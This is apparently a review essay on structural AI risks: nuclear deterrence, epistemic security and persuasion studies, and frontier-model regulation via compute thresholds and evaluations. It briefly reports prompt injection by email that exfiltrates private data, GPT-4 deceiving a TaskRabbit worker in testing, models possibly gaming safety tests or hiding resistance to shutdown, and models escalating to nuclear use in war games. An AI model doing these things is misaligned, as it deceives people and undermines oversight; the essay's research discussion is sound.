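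The two groups disagreed somewhat about chokepoints, the narrow passages that some submarines must cross. Horowitz and colleagues said that only Chinese and British submarines had to use them to reach their main targets, and that both countries could compensate. Boulanin and colleagues thought drones there could also worry France and India, which have few submarines.

Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas replied to Lieber and Press in *New Era or New Error?* (2019). They argued that the 2017 article gave no technically valid basis for thinking that American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. Defenders can also adapt, and FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the search for them as two systems that evolve together. Analysts who assume that only the seeker's technology improves will overestimate the danger.

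Some analysts, whom NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* calls optimists, also make a political argument that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. In the example above, an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher would still face a 64% chance of some retaliation, and one missile could destroy a city. This view has some historical support. According to Ludvik, several great powers considered disarming a smaller nuclear rival during a crisis, but none did. However, there have been few such crises, and other factors, such as the rival's conventional forces, also held the great powers back.

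Lieber and Press accepted that the strongest countries could still protect their weapons, so the dispute is mainly about weaker states with small arsenals, such as North Korea. The sceptics make a good case that a rational attacker would rarely risk a first strike, but they do not show that a frightened defender would trust this reasoning. Horowitz and colleagues conceded that a government that wrongly believed it was vulnerable could still raise its alert level or delegate the authority to launch.

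AI has advanced very quickly since these studies appeared, which weakens any reassurance based on immature software. Sensing underwater and hitting a moving target are difficult partly for reasons other than software, so these difficulties remain better grounds for scepticism.

### Accidents with nuclear systems

The same studies also discuss the danger of accidents. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that he suspected a malfunction. Horowitz and colleagues used the case to explain automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. In Iraq in 2003, the operators of American Patriot air-defence batteries had the final say over firing, but they trusted incorrect signals and shot down two friendly aircraft.

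Another danger is flash escalation, in which opposing autonomous systems respond to each other too quickly for people to stop them. Governments can reduce such accidents by testing systems more thoroughly, checking warnings against independent sensors and giving people time to intervene. These measures would not remove the fear of a disarming strike, and more reliable software could increase that fear if it helped an enemy locate a country's nuclear weapons more accurately.

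Fear can also make accidents more likely. Horowitz and colleagues argued that a country unsure of its ability to retaliate would be more willing to accept risky automation. The Soviet Union, afraid that an American strike might kill its leaders, reportedly considered a system that would launch surviving missiles automatically. According to Geist and Lohn, the Soviets seem to have chosen a version that kept a human in the decision. If an automated system launched missiles because of a technical fault, the accident would still have a structural cause, because the country would have built the system out of fear that it couldn't otherwise retaliate.

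AI could also improve stability. Better warning systems could produce fewer false alarms and give leaders more time, and image analysis could help inspectors verify treaties. Horowitz and colleagues reached no conclusion about the net effect because it depended on where countries used automation and how well they designed it.

### Newer assessments and promises of human control

Much of the later debate concerns automation inside nuclear forces. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) compares the arguments for and against it. Supporters hope it will make early warning more accurate and retaliation more credible. Critics expect the systems to fail, partly because there is too little data from real nuclear wars to train them.

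Language models have raised a new concern that leaders might take their advice in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models play the governments of fictional countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did occur, and no model chose to give way to its opponent. Neither experiment shows how a real leader would use such advice, since the models faced no real consequences and no human advisers challenged them.

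Governments have responded mainly with promises to keep people in control. The United States, Britain and France promised this in 2022, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control (Lederer, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, 2026). All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference. In October, the United Nations had announced a wider initiative on military AI (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026).

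These promises address automated launch but do little about the fear of losing a deterrent. A president can be fully in control of the decision and still order an early strike because the country's launchers seem about to be destroyed. Limits on where countries place weapons and sensors, or better protection for their launchers, would do more to reduce that fear.

### Tests of single models and the EU's military exclusion

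Testing a single model could still provide useful evidence. Testers could measure how often a tracking system finds a launcher, how easily decoys fool it and how many false alarms it produces. They could also check whether a language model tends to recommend escalation. Such tests would not measure the number of weapons on each side, the quality of the sensors or what each government believes about the other, and they would also have the general limits of model evaluation.

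An engineer would normally welcome a model that recognises launchers 99% of the time, but it could be bad news for the country that owns the launchers. A poor test result would reassure that country only if it could see the test and trust it, and armed forces have strong reasons to keep such results secret.

The EU's AI Act largely does not cover this field. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the operator is an army or a private company. A system that also has civilian uses still falls under the Act for those uses. A company selling a general-purpose model in Europe therefore keeps its ordinary duties even if an army is among its customers, but a missile-tracking system that the army builds for itself is outside the Act.

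This exclusion fits the division-of-labour reading, since the EU deliberately left military AI to national governments and other institutions. Nuclear specialists were also studying the problem, with separate funding, before frontier regulation began. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, funded SIPRI's project and helped fund the work of Horowitz and colleagues. Even without the exclusion, the Act could have done little about nuclear forces worldwide, because France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons.

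## Epistemic security as a structural concern

Epistemic security is a society's ability to produce, share and assess reliable information, and so to make informed collective decisions. It matters in a nuclear crisis, when leaders may have to act on warnings they cannot check, and in a pandemic or a bank run, when citizens must decide quickly which reports and officials to believe. AI could weaken it through misuse, by helping propagandists, but also by making it harder for everyone else to judge what is true.

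### The 2020 report

*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin et al., 2020) calls a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. The report was a joint project of CSER, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Because the definition concerns processes, a society where most of what people read is true could still be insecure if they could not tell which parts were false.

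The report describes several ways modern technology makes this harder. People have far more information than they can read, so essential advice may never reach them, and publishers are tempted to sacrifice accuracy for attention. Online communities that reject outside information form quickly and persist. Text-writing software and recommendation algorithms also make it harder to judge whether a source is trustworthy. In the 2022 article *Exploring epistemic security*, Seger added that people often believe a claim because many others seem to, a shortcut that automated accounts can exploit.

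Technology also helps people spread falsehoods, both deliberately, as what the 2020 report calls adversaries, and carelessly, as blunderers. In 2017, two men shouting on an underground platform set off a stampede at Oxford Circus in London, and false reports on Twitter of gunshots made it worse. As Seger points out, nobody intended the panic. AI has probably contributed to some newer blunders. According to CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, outside researchers found AI-generated or otherwise erroneous references in reports by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. By one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were wrong.

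To study these threats, workshop participants worked through six invented crises. CSER lists them as a global health crisis, a character assassination, a state fake news campaign, an economic collapse, xenophobic ethnic cleansing and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. The organisers mapped how adversaries, the public and groups trying to contain the crisis affected one another, and looked for places to intervene. The maps record expert judgements about hypothetical events, so they are better for finding weak points than for estimating how likely or harmful a crisis would be.

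The report made seven recommendations. One was to deter the spread of falsehoods, for example by penalising people who spread them knowingly and fining information organisations that skip basic fact-checking. Others were to certify responsible sources, amplify reliable information and watch for manipulation during crises. The rest concerned mapping information systems and building a network of experts. Seger and colleagues warned against addressing each threat separately, because a solution to one can worsen another. For instance, a campaign that taught people to distrust online videos might lead them to ignore a genuine emergency broadcast.

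### How fakes devalue genuine evidence

A made-up example shows why the problem goes beyond misuse. Suppose a newsroom has a detector that catches 90% of fake video clips and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. Both rates stay the same, but the share of fakes among incoming clips rises.

| Share of clips that are fake | Chance that a clip that passes is genuine | Chance that a flagged clip is genuine |
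|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 85% |
| 30% | 96% | 11% |
| 70% | 80% | 2% |

In the last row, 700 of every 1,000 clips are fake and 300 are genuine. The detector passes 70 of the fakes and 285 of the genuine clips, so 285 of the 355 that pass, or 80%, are genuine.

Even an editor who has never been fooled by a fake is worse off. She used to be nearly certain that a clip that passed the detector was genuine, and now she has to allow a one-in-five chance that it is fake. She could add a second, equally good detector that makes its mistakes independently. A clip that passed both would have about a 97% chance of being genuine, but the newsroom would have to pay for the extra check and would reject about 10% of genuine clips instead of 5%. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) calls such burdens an "epistemic tax" and warns that societies might rationally stop relying on digital evidence.

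Because of this doubt, people accused of wrongdoing can more plausibly dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Seger reports that claims about faked videos helped to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a Malaysian cabinet minister.

The loss is a negative externality, since the people who make fakes bear very little of it. If 1,000 people each made an equal share of the fakes in the last row, stopping one of them would leave the 80% figure almost unchanged. Some of the 1,000 might be pranksters or advertisers who don't want to damage public trust. *The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise argues that no single use of AI fundamentally undermines shared knowledge, but that many uses together can.

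The example leaves out what viewers know about the source of a clip. If a broadcaster almost never shows fakes, its audience stays near the top row however many fakes circulate elsewhere. Trusted institutions and technical methods of proving where a recording came from can therefore protect a society even when detectors do not improve.

### Persuasion as a model capability

AI developers have turned part of this concern into something they can test in a single model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* listed persuasion as one of four risk categories to track, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The company removed it in April 2025, writing in the new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would continue to prohibit the use of its products for political manipulation,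 investigate misuse and support standards for showing where content came from.

The new framework tracks only capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be measurable, newly possible because of frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow loss of trust fits these criteria poorly. OpenAI's reasoning is consistent with leaving such harms for others to address, but OpenAI did not assign that work to anyone. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

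Google DeepMind tests for "harmful manipulation", a risk that also appears in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) studied Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants talked with a version told to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked with a version that had a hidden goal but no instruction to use those tactics, and a control group read information cards.

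In conversations about public policy, the manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but neither changed significantly more than the other. Counting manipulative replies would therefore have been a poor way to predict the model's influence. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries, so findings from one place may not apply elsewhere.

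### What the persuasion experiments found

The largest study of political persuasion by AI had 76,977 British participants. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had each participant talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

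The average setup moved opinions by 9.4 points, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move them by 15.9. When they recontacted participants in one experiment a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims.

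Many of those claims were wrong. In the average setup, a model made 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, and 16% of them, or roughly one, were inaccurate. In the most persuasive setups it made 22.1, and about 30% of them, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. Telling one model to invent information did not make it significantly more convincing, so the inaccuracy did not seem to cause the extra persuasion.

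Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that using ten times as much training compute would make a model only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A compute threshold would therefore be a poor guide to how persuasive a model is.

Newer models have done better against human competitors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared conversations with AI to a campaign video about immigration. The conversations raised support for the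 immigration policy by about 20 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. A similar study of an older model had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the setups that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so a test that measures only opinions could misjudge the effect on behaviour.

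A chatbot's influence also depends on the setting, and can be reduced without changing the model. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, found that a chatbot was less persuasive when it disclosed its intent to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief warning before the conversation also reduced persuasion.

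These experiments are good evidence that a short conversation can change opinions and some low-effort behaviour. They are much weaker evidence about a whole society's supply of information, because the researchers paid participants to talk with an AI that had no opponent. Suppose two rival parties each use the most persuasive setup on the same voter and their effects cancel out. Her opinion does not change, but she hears about 13 inaccurate claims, compared with about two from two average chatbots. Neither party can switch to a more accurate but less persuasive chatbot without losing ground to the other. This is the same kind of collective action problem as two companies skipping safety tests, and measuring either chatbot's persuasiveness on its own would not reveal it.

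AI systems may also learn from one another's output. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes how an AI-written news report could spread through other AI systems, and how widespread reliance on similar systems could narrow the ways people frame problems and weigh evidence. Both possibilities overlap with the worry that people will lose influence over their own culture.

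### The dispute over misinformation

Some researchers think commentators have greatly overstated the harm from misinformation. In a 2024 review in *Nature*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues found that most people see little false or inflammatory content online, and that exposure is concentrated in a narrow fringe with strong motives to seek it out. They also disputed that algorithms are mainly responsible for that exposure. If they are right, most people's situation is close to the top row of the detector table, where a clip that passes is almost certainly genuine.

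In their 2025 persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned whether people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI outside a survey. The petition study also suggests that getting people to engage may be harder than finding the right argument.

One reply is that low average exposure can hide serious harm in a crisis. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) reports that false rumours on WhatsApp in 2019 led customers of Metro Bank, a solvent British bank, to withdraw money. A rumour can cause a bank run without most of the country believing it. The share of fakes can also rise sharply for a few hours after an attack or disaster, even if it is tiny over a whole year. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore recommends judging information disorder by its effect on coordination and crisis response, not by the amount of synthetic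 content.

Another reply is that chatbots have removed part of the exposure problem, since hundreds of millions of people already use them each week and some discuss politics with them. But most of those chatbots are not instructed to persuade anyone, so the experimental results probably overstate their ordinary influence.

The sceptics have good evidence against the claim that most people encounter a great deal of false information. That evidence is less relevant to whether people have begun to discount genuine evidence. Ferrara lists measuring epistemic security as a task for future research.

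### Later use of the term

Seger continued this work at the British think tank Demos, whose discussion paper *Epistemic security 2029* called for stronger protection of the UK's "information supply chain". In September 2025 Demos and the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security brought together 30 experts to examine four new crises. Seger (2026) published the results in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*.

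One of the new scenarios is a bank run. Hostile states spread exaggerated stories about British banks, thieves take small sums from real accounts, and critics present the thefts as proof of a cover-up. Deepfakes of trusted financial figures add to the panic until mass withdrawals cause the banking system to fail. The other scenarios concern a chemical attack falsely blamed on a minority, a legal system that can no longer verify its records, and a foreign power that exploits its control of digital infrastructure.

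Seger says that similar exercises anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and events resembling the 2024 riots that followed an attack in Southport, England. This gives the method some support, but scenarios that cover so many kinds of crisis are likely to resemble some later event. Managing the risks of advanced AI was only one of the seven areas in which the experts recommended action. Others included local news, media literacy, cybersecurity and crisis rules for online platforms.

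Other organisations now use the term for the health of public knowledge in general. GFMD, an international network that supports journalism, distinguishes epistemic security, which concerns the stability of the system that produces knowledge, from information integrity, which concerns the quality of content. Higgins and Martin (2026) write in *Verification, Deliberation, Accountability* that epistemic security determines whether a democracy is healthy, and that democracies without it become hollow and eventually collapse.

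## Why the individual frontier model became the unit of regulation

Nuclear stability and epistemic security depend on how governments, companies and citizens respond to one another, so a regulator trying to protect them has no single object to inspect. A regulator can inspect a frontier model, because one company trains it on hardware that is hard to hide, and the company can test it before anyone else uses it.

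Two papers from 2023 proposed a policy based on these facts. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) explained how developers could test such models for dangers. In July, Anderljung and colleagues set out what governments should require of the developers.

Many existing and proposed AI rules at the time applied to particular uses, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules were valuable but would miss some of the most severe risks, for three reasons: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to keep a released model from causing harm, and models spread quickly. If all three are true, a rule that applies only when a hospital or power station uses a model comes too late, because by then a criminal may have a copy and would use it without seeking a regulator's approval. Legal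 duties therefore have to start while the company is still developing the model.

### Capabilities that appear unexpectedly

Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error on its training task will fall as they add compute, data and parameters. They are much worse at predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill. Anderljung and colleagues cite language models that suddenly improved at modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi.

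People also discover some of a model's abilities after its release. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems when prompted to reason step by step. Customers can add further abilities by training a model on their own data or connecting it to tools such as a search engine.

Some researchers argue that the sudden jumps are a mirage created by how the tests are scored. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right independently. If its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 90% and then to 99%, its chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1% to 35% and then to 90%. A test that accepts only perfect answers therefore shows a sudden jump even though the underlying skill improves steadily.

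Anderljung and colleagues replied that the leap is often what matters. A passenger, for example, cares whether a self-driving car crashes, not whether its steering was nearly correct. They added that researchers often don't know in advance which smoother measure would predict the result they care about. This is a good reply for regulators, who need a warning before a model becomes dangerous. But it makes the premise depend partly on what researchers don't know, so better forecasting would weaken the premise.

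### Whether safety is a property of a model

The second premise concerns models already in use. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but users find prompts that get around the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant reading it sends them the owner's private data. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that no one yet had a reliable way to control what powerful models do.

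In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a more basic problem in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argued that even a model that always followed its safety training could help criminals. For example, a phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model does not have access to. A model could avoid writing any phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

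They made the same argument about propaganda and biological weapons. A propagandist can ask a model for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context separately. Someone making a weapon would mostly ask ordinary questions about biology, and would still have to obtain materials and grow the organism safely.

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted most defences against misuse to be outside the model, in the places where attackers use its output. Email filters, for example, stop phishing messages whoever wrote them. They noted that a company hosting a model can also examine hundreds of a customer's requests together, which reveals much more about the customer's purpose than any single request. They accepted that a model should always refuse to produce some things, such as sexual images of children, and said their argument applied less strongly to accidents than to misuse.

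The essay disagrees with the 2023 paper less than the essay's title suggests. Anderljung and colleagues had already written that the harm from a model's action may depend almost entirely on circumstances its developers cannot see, but they concluded that a developer should sometimes restrict a model or keep it off the market. Cullen O'Keefe, a co-author of the 2023 paper, replied to the essay in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, arguing that some safeguards work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it.

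O'Keefe's position is more convincing, because the best place for a safeguard depends on which other defences exist. Email filters have had decades to improve, but withholding a model may be the only protection against a new pathogen until better defences are ready. The essay's judgement about bioweapons also concerned the models of early 2024, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wanted testers to watch for new abilities that would help attackers.

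Safety engineers have long assessed a whole system in its setting, which for a self-driving car includes the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this downstream safety. It calls work on frontier models upstream safety, because that work usually considers dangers without reference to a particular application. A regulator who checks only the model leaves the downstream work to somebody else.

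### Models that spread quickly

The third premise depends on models being much cheaper to run than to create. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, so far more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build one.

Anderljung and colleagues gave examples of how fast models or their abilities had spread. In February 2023 Meta released its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted its parameters on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting it to imitate ChatGPT. DeepMind surpassed GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it, and outside researchers needed about two years to reproduce DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins.

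The paper acknowledges that these examples are not a representative sample. Later research suggested that cheap imitations like Stanford's did not match the original model's abilities. But the LLaMA case shows why a duty that begins at public release can come too late, and thieves could steal a model even earlier.

The premise also limits what frontier regulation can achieve. If others can reproduce a dangerous model within a year or two, rules for the leading developers mainly delay the danger. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that if millions of people could build such models, governments might have to focus on how people use them and on defending against dangerous uses. For example, they wanted companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, but their paper did not develop such measures.

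### Standards, visibility and compliance

Anderljung and colleagues proposed a regulatory system with three building blocks. The first is a process in which AI developers, academics and consumer representatives help write and update safety standards. The second lets regulators see what developers are doing, through disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The third is a set of measures to get developers to comply, from voluntary certification to fines and licences.

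The standards would link each model's release to its assessed risk. They would let a developer release a model freely if severe harm was extremely unlikely. If the assessment was inconclusive, the developer might monitor the model closely for a year. A model with both safe and dangerous uses might need identity checks on customers or limits on certain applications. If the developer could not reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it should not release the model and should consider deleting it.

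Licences were the strictest option. A government could require one before release, as it does for drugs, or before development, as the United States does for testing experimental aircraft. Anderljung and colleagues thought licences were justified only for the most dangerous activities and might be excessive for the models of 2023. They also warned that licensing could concentrate power in licensed companies, that governments could abuse their new authority, and that industry could gain too much influence over its regulators. They suggested countermeasures to these possible structural effects of the regulation itself, such as stronger powers to deal with dominant companies, but left the details to later work.

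Structural reasoning also helped justify regulation itself. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argued that companies could not regulate themselves adequately, partly because of market pressure and negative externalities. A binding standard that applies to every competitor works like the fine in the earlier example of two companies. Frontier regulation could therefore reduce one structural risk, the race to cut corners on safety, even though it examines one model at a time. It would do much less to prevent harms from models that pass every test.

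The 2023 paper called frontier rules one part of a wider policy portfolio and acknowledged "many risks and harms that this proposal will not address". This is good evidence that the proposal was meant to leave those risks to other policies.

### Compute thresholds

A law needs a test for which models it covers, and if a duty applies before training, the test for that duty cannot depend on abilities that nobody can observe until later. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* found wide agreement among governments and companies that the law should recognise the most advanced systems as a separate category, although laws differ in what they call it.

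Anderljung and colleagues did not firmly recommend a way to define a frontier model, but they saw several advantages in a threshold based on training compute. The threshold is simple and objective, and developers can tell before training whether it applies. It also tends to exempt the developers who could least afford to comply, since 10²⁶ operations would have cost roughly $100 million or more at 2023 prices.

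Engineers often estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the computer works out how to adjust the model. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the calculation is:

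6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model's training compute is nine times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations but 10% below the 10²⁶ in the revoked US executive order. The EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk as the AI Act defines it, whereas the US order would not have required a report on it under that threshold.

The result also depends on what counts as training. After the main run, developers train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports estimates that this later stage uses 10% to 20% of all training compute. If it used 20% in the example, the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the US threshold.

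Lawmakers face many similar choices, such as whether to count failed runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could exploit a rule that leaves out discarded work. It recommends counting the compute used for a "teacher" model when a developer trains a smaller model to copy it.

Better algorithms cause a bigger problem, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At those rates, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in somewhere between seven and 25 months. A fixed threshold would then miss models as dangerous as those it was meant to catch.

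One remedy is to lower the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that would reduce it automatically as algorithms improved, as some laws adjust sums of money for inflation. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the European Commission can already change the EU's threshold to reflect more efficient algorithms and hardware. But each reduction brings more developers under regulation. *The Closing Window* concludes that regulating compute would probably become infeasible if a dangerous model eventually needed only one consumer graphics chip.

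*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) offers a partial answer. Researchers need compute to develop and check new algorithms, so limits on compute may also slow the progress that erodes a threshold. This helps a government that restricts access to chips, but not one that only requires reports on large training runs.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when it runs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through a problem before answering. o1 does better on many tasks when it has more time. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think training o1-mini almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

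*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that existing thresholds do not count this later use of compute. Ansari suggests that an ability that would need 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a score that is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the compute used to train the model and the compute used to run it. With equal weights, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute would get the same score if it used a hundred times as much while running. The score describes ability better than training compute alone, but a regulator could not rely on it before training, because customers and developers decide later how long to run the model.

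These problems also weaken the link between compute and ability that made regulation practical. Caputo (2025) sees growing evidence that progress no longer depends mainly on ever larger training runs.

There is no agreement on where to set the threshold either. Narayanan and Kapoor said that policymakers had settled on 10²⁶ "rather arbitrarily". *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) found four proposals for international agreements that would ban training above a specific amount of compute, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Sara Hooker, a contributor to the 2023 paper, later called fixed thresholds "shortsighted".

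Most of this criticism targets thresholds as a measure of danger. Schuett and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, defend them only as a first filter before a closer assessment. Ansari also considers them useful for that purpose, but not sufficient. A rough filter is tolerable if it catches nearly all the dangerous models and the harmless ones are exempted after the closer assessment. Models like o1-mini are a serious problem for this defence because they may fall below the threshold and never be assessed more closely.

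### Tests for extreme risks

That next stage relies on model evaluations. Shevlane and colleagues divided these into dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including breaking into computer systems, deceiving people, acquiring weapons, building other AI systems and spreading copies of itself.

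Such testing had already begun. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, a team at the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could spread by itself. During the tests, GPT-4 wrote deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. Google DeepMind was developing a game in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word.

Alignment is harder to test, because a model may say that it does not mind being shut down and still resist when it has a real opportunity. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful aims. They also recommended testing smaller models before a large training run, repeating the tests during training, and testing again before and after release. Worrying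 results could lead developers to delay training or cancel the release.

Shevlane and colleagues' definition of extreme harm is broader than their tests. It includes tens of thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but also war between states, serious decline in public debate, and people and governments losing power on a large scale. But the tests cover only harm from misuse or misalignment. The paper calls structural risks important but leaves them out of scope because these risks "depend so heavily on factors external to the model". A war between states would count as an extreme harm, but the tests would not cover one that began because a government feared its rival's missile-tracking software.

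The exclusion is reasonable in a paper about testing models, and Shevlane and colleagues stated it openly. They also called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and listed factors outside the AI system first among its limitations. Problems arise if governments treat the tests as a complete account of the danger. The paper also warned that too much trust in good results could lead developers to release risky models.

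They also recognised that testing could change developers' incentives. If one company shares its results, a competitor that learns it is behind may cut back on safety to catch up. They suggested that companies tell each other promptly about alignment problems but report dangerous capabilities only above a high threshold, so that the reports reveal less about commercial progress. Developers might also train models to pass the tests without making them safer, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests.

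### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that frontier AI may need special rules but would apply them to large developers, an approach they call entity-based regulation. In their example, the rules would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. Those firms and their budgets change more slowly than their models, so lawmakers would have to revise the test less often.

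They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory, but a failure in a bank's own procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so governments supervise the bank itself. Similarly, an AI company might create dangers that are not properties of a model, for example by letting a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm or failing to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

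Rules that apply to each model separately can also miss dangers that arise when models are combined. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is below the threshold. A company might have one model that is very good at acting independently and another that has knowledge of dangerous biology, and the serious risk might arise only when the two work together.

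Supervising the company also avoids the question of when an updated model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it finds in its models, and separately on major decisions in between. They oppose making the law's coverage depend on whether a model has dangerous abilities, because a company could then avoid regulation by not looking for them.

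A company might try to escape the spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot in such a small industry. Their answer is weaker for dangerous models from smaller developers. If the third premise of the 2023 paper is right, today's frontier abilities will soon be available to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good solution for risks from models behind the frontier, although they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

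They also consider a compromise in which training one model above a compute threshold would bring all of a company's risky activities under supervision. A company could still apply the test in advance, and supervision would cover its security and internal management. Compute would still be difficult to count.

Entity-based regulation comes somewhat closer to the structural perspective. In the case of the 2018 Uber crash, a supervisor of the whole company could have asked who was allowed to switch off the emergency brake, and why the engineers felt under pressure to do so. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that an attack on one widely used AI system could disrupt businesses throughout the economy, even if the underlying model had no catastrophic abilities. But a national supervisor of large AI companies would still have little control over rivalry between countries, or over what happens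 when millions of other firms replace workers with AI.

In the United States, both approaches are now under discussion. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, says that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of individual frontier models without specifying its criteria.

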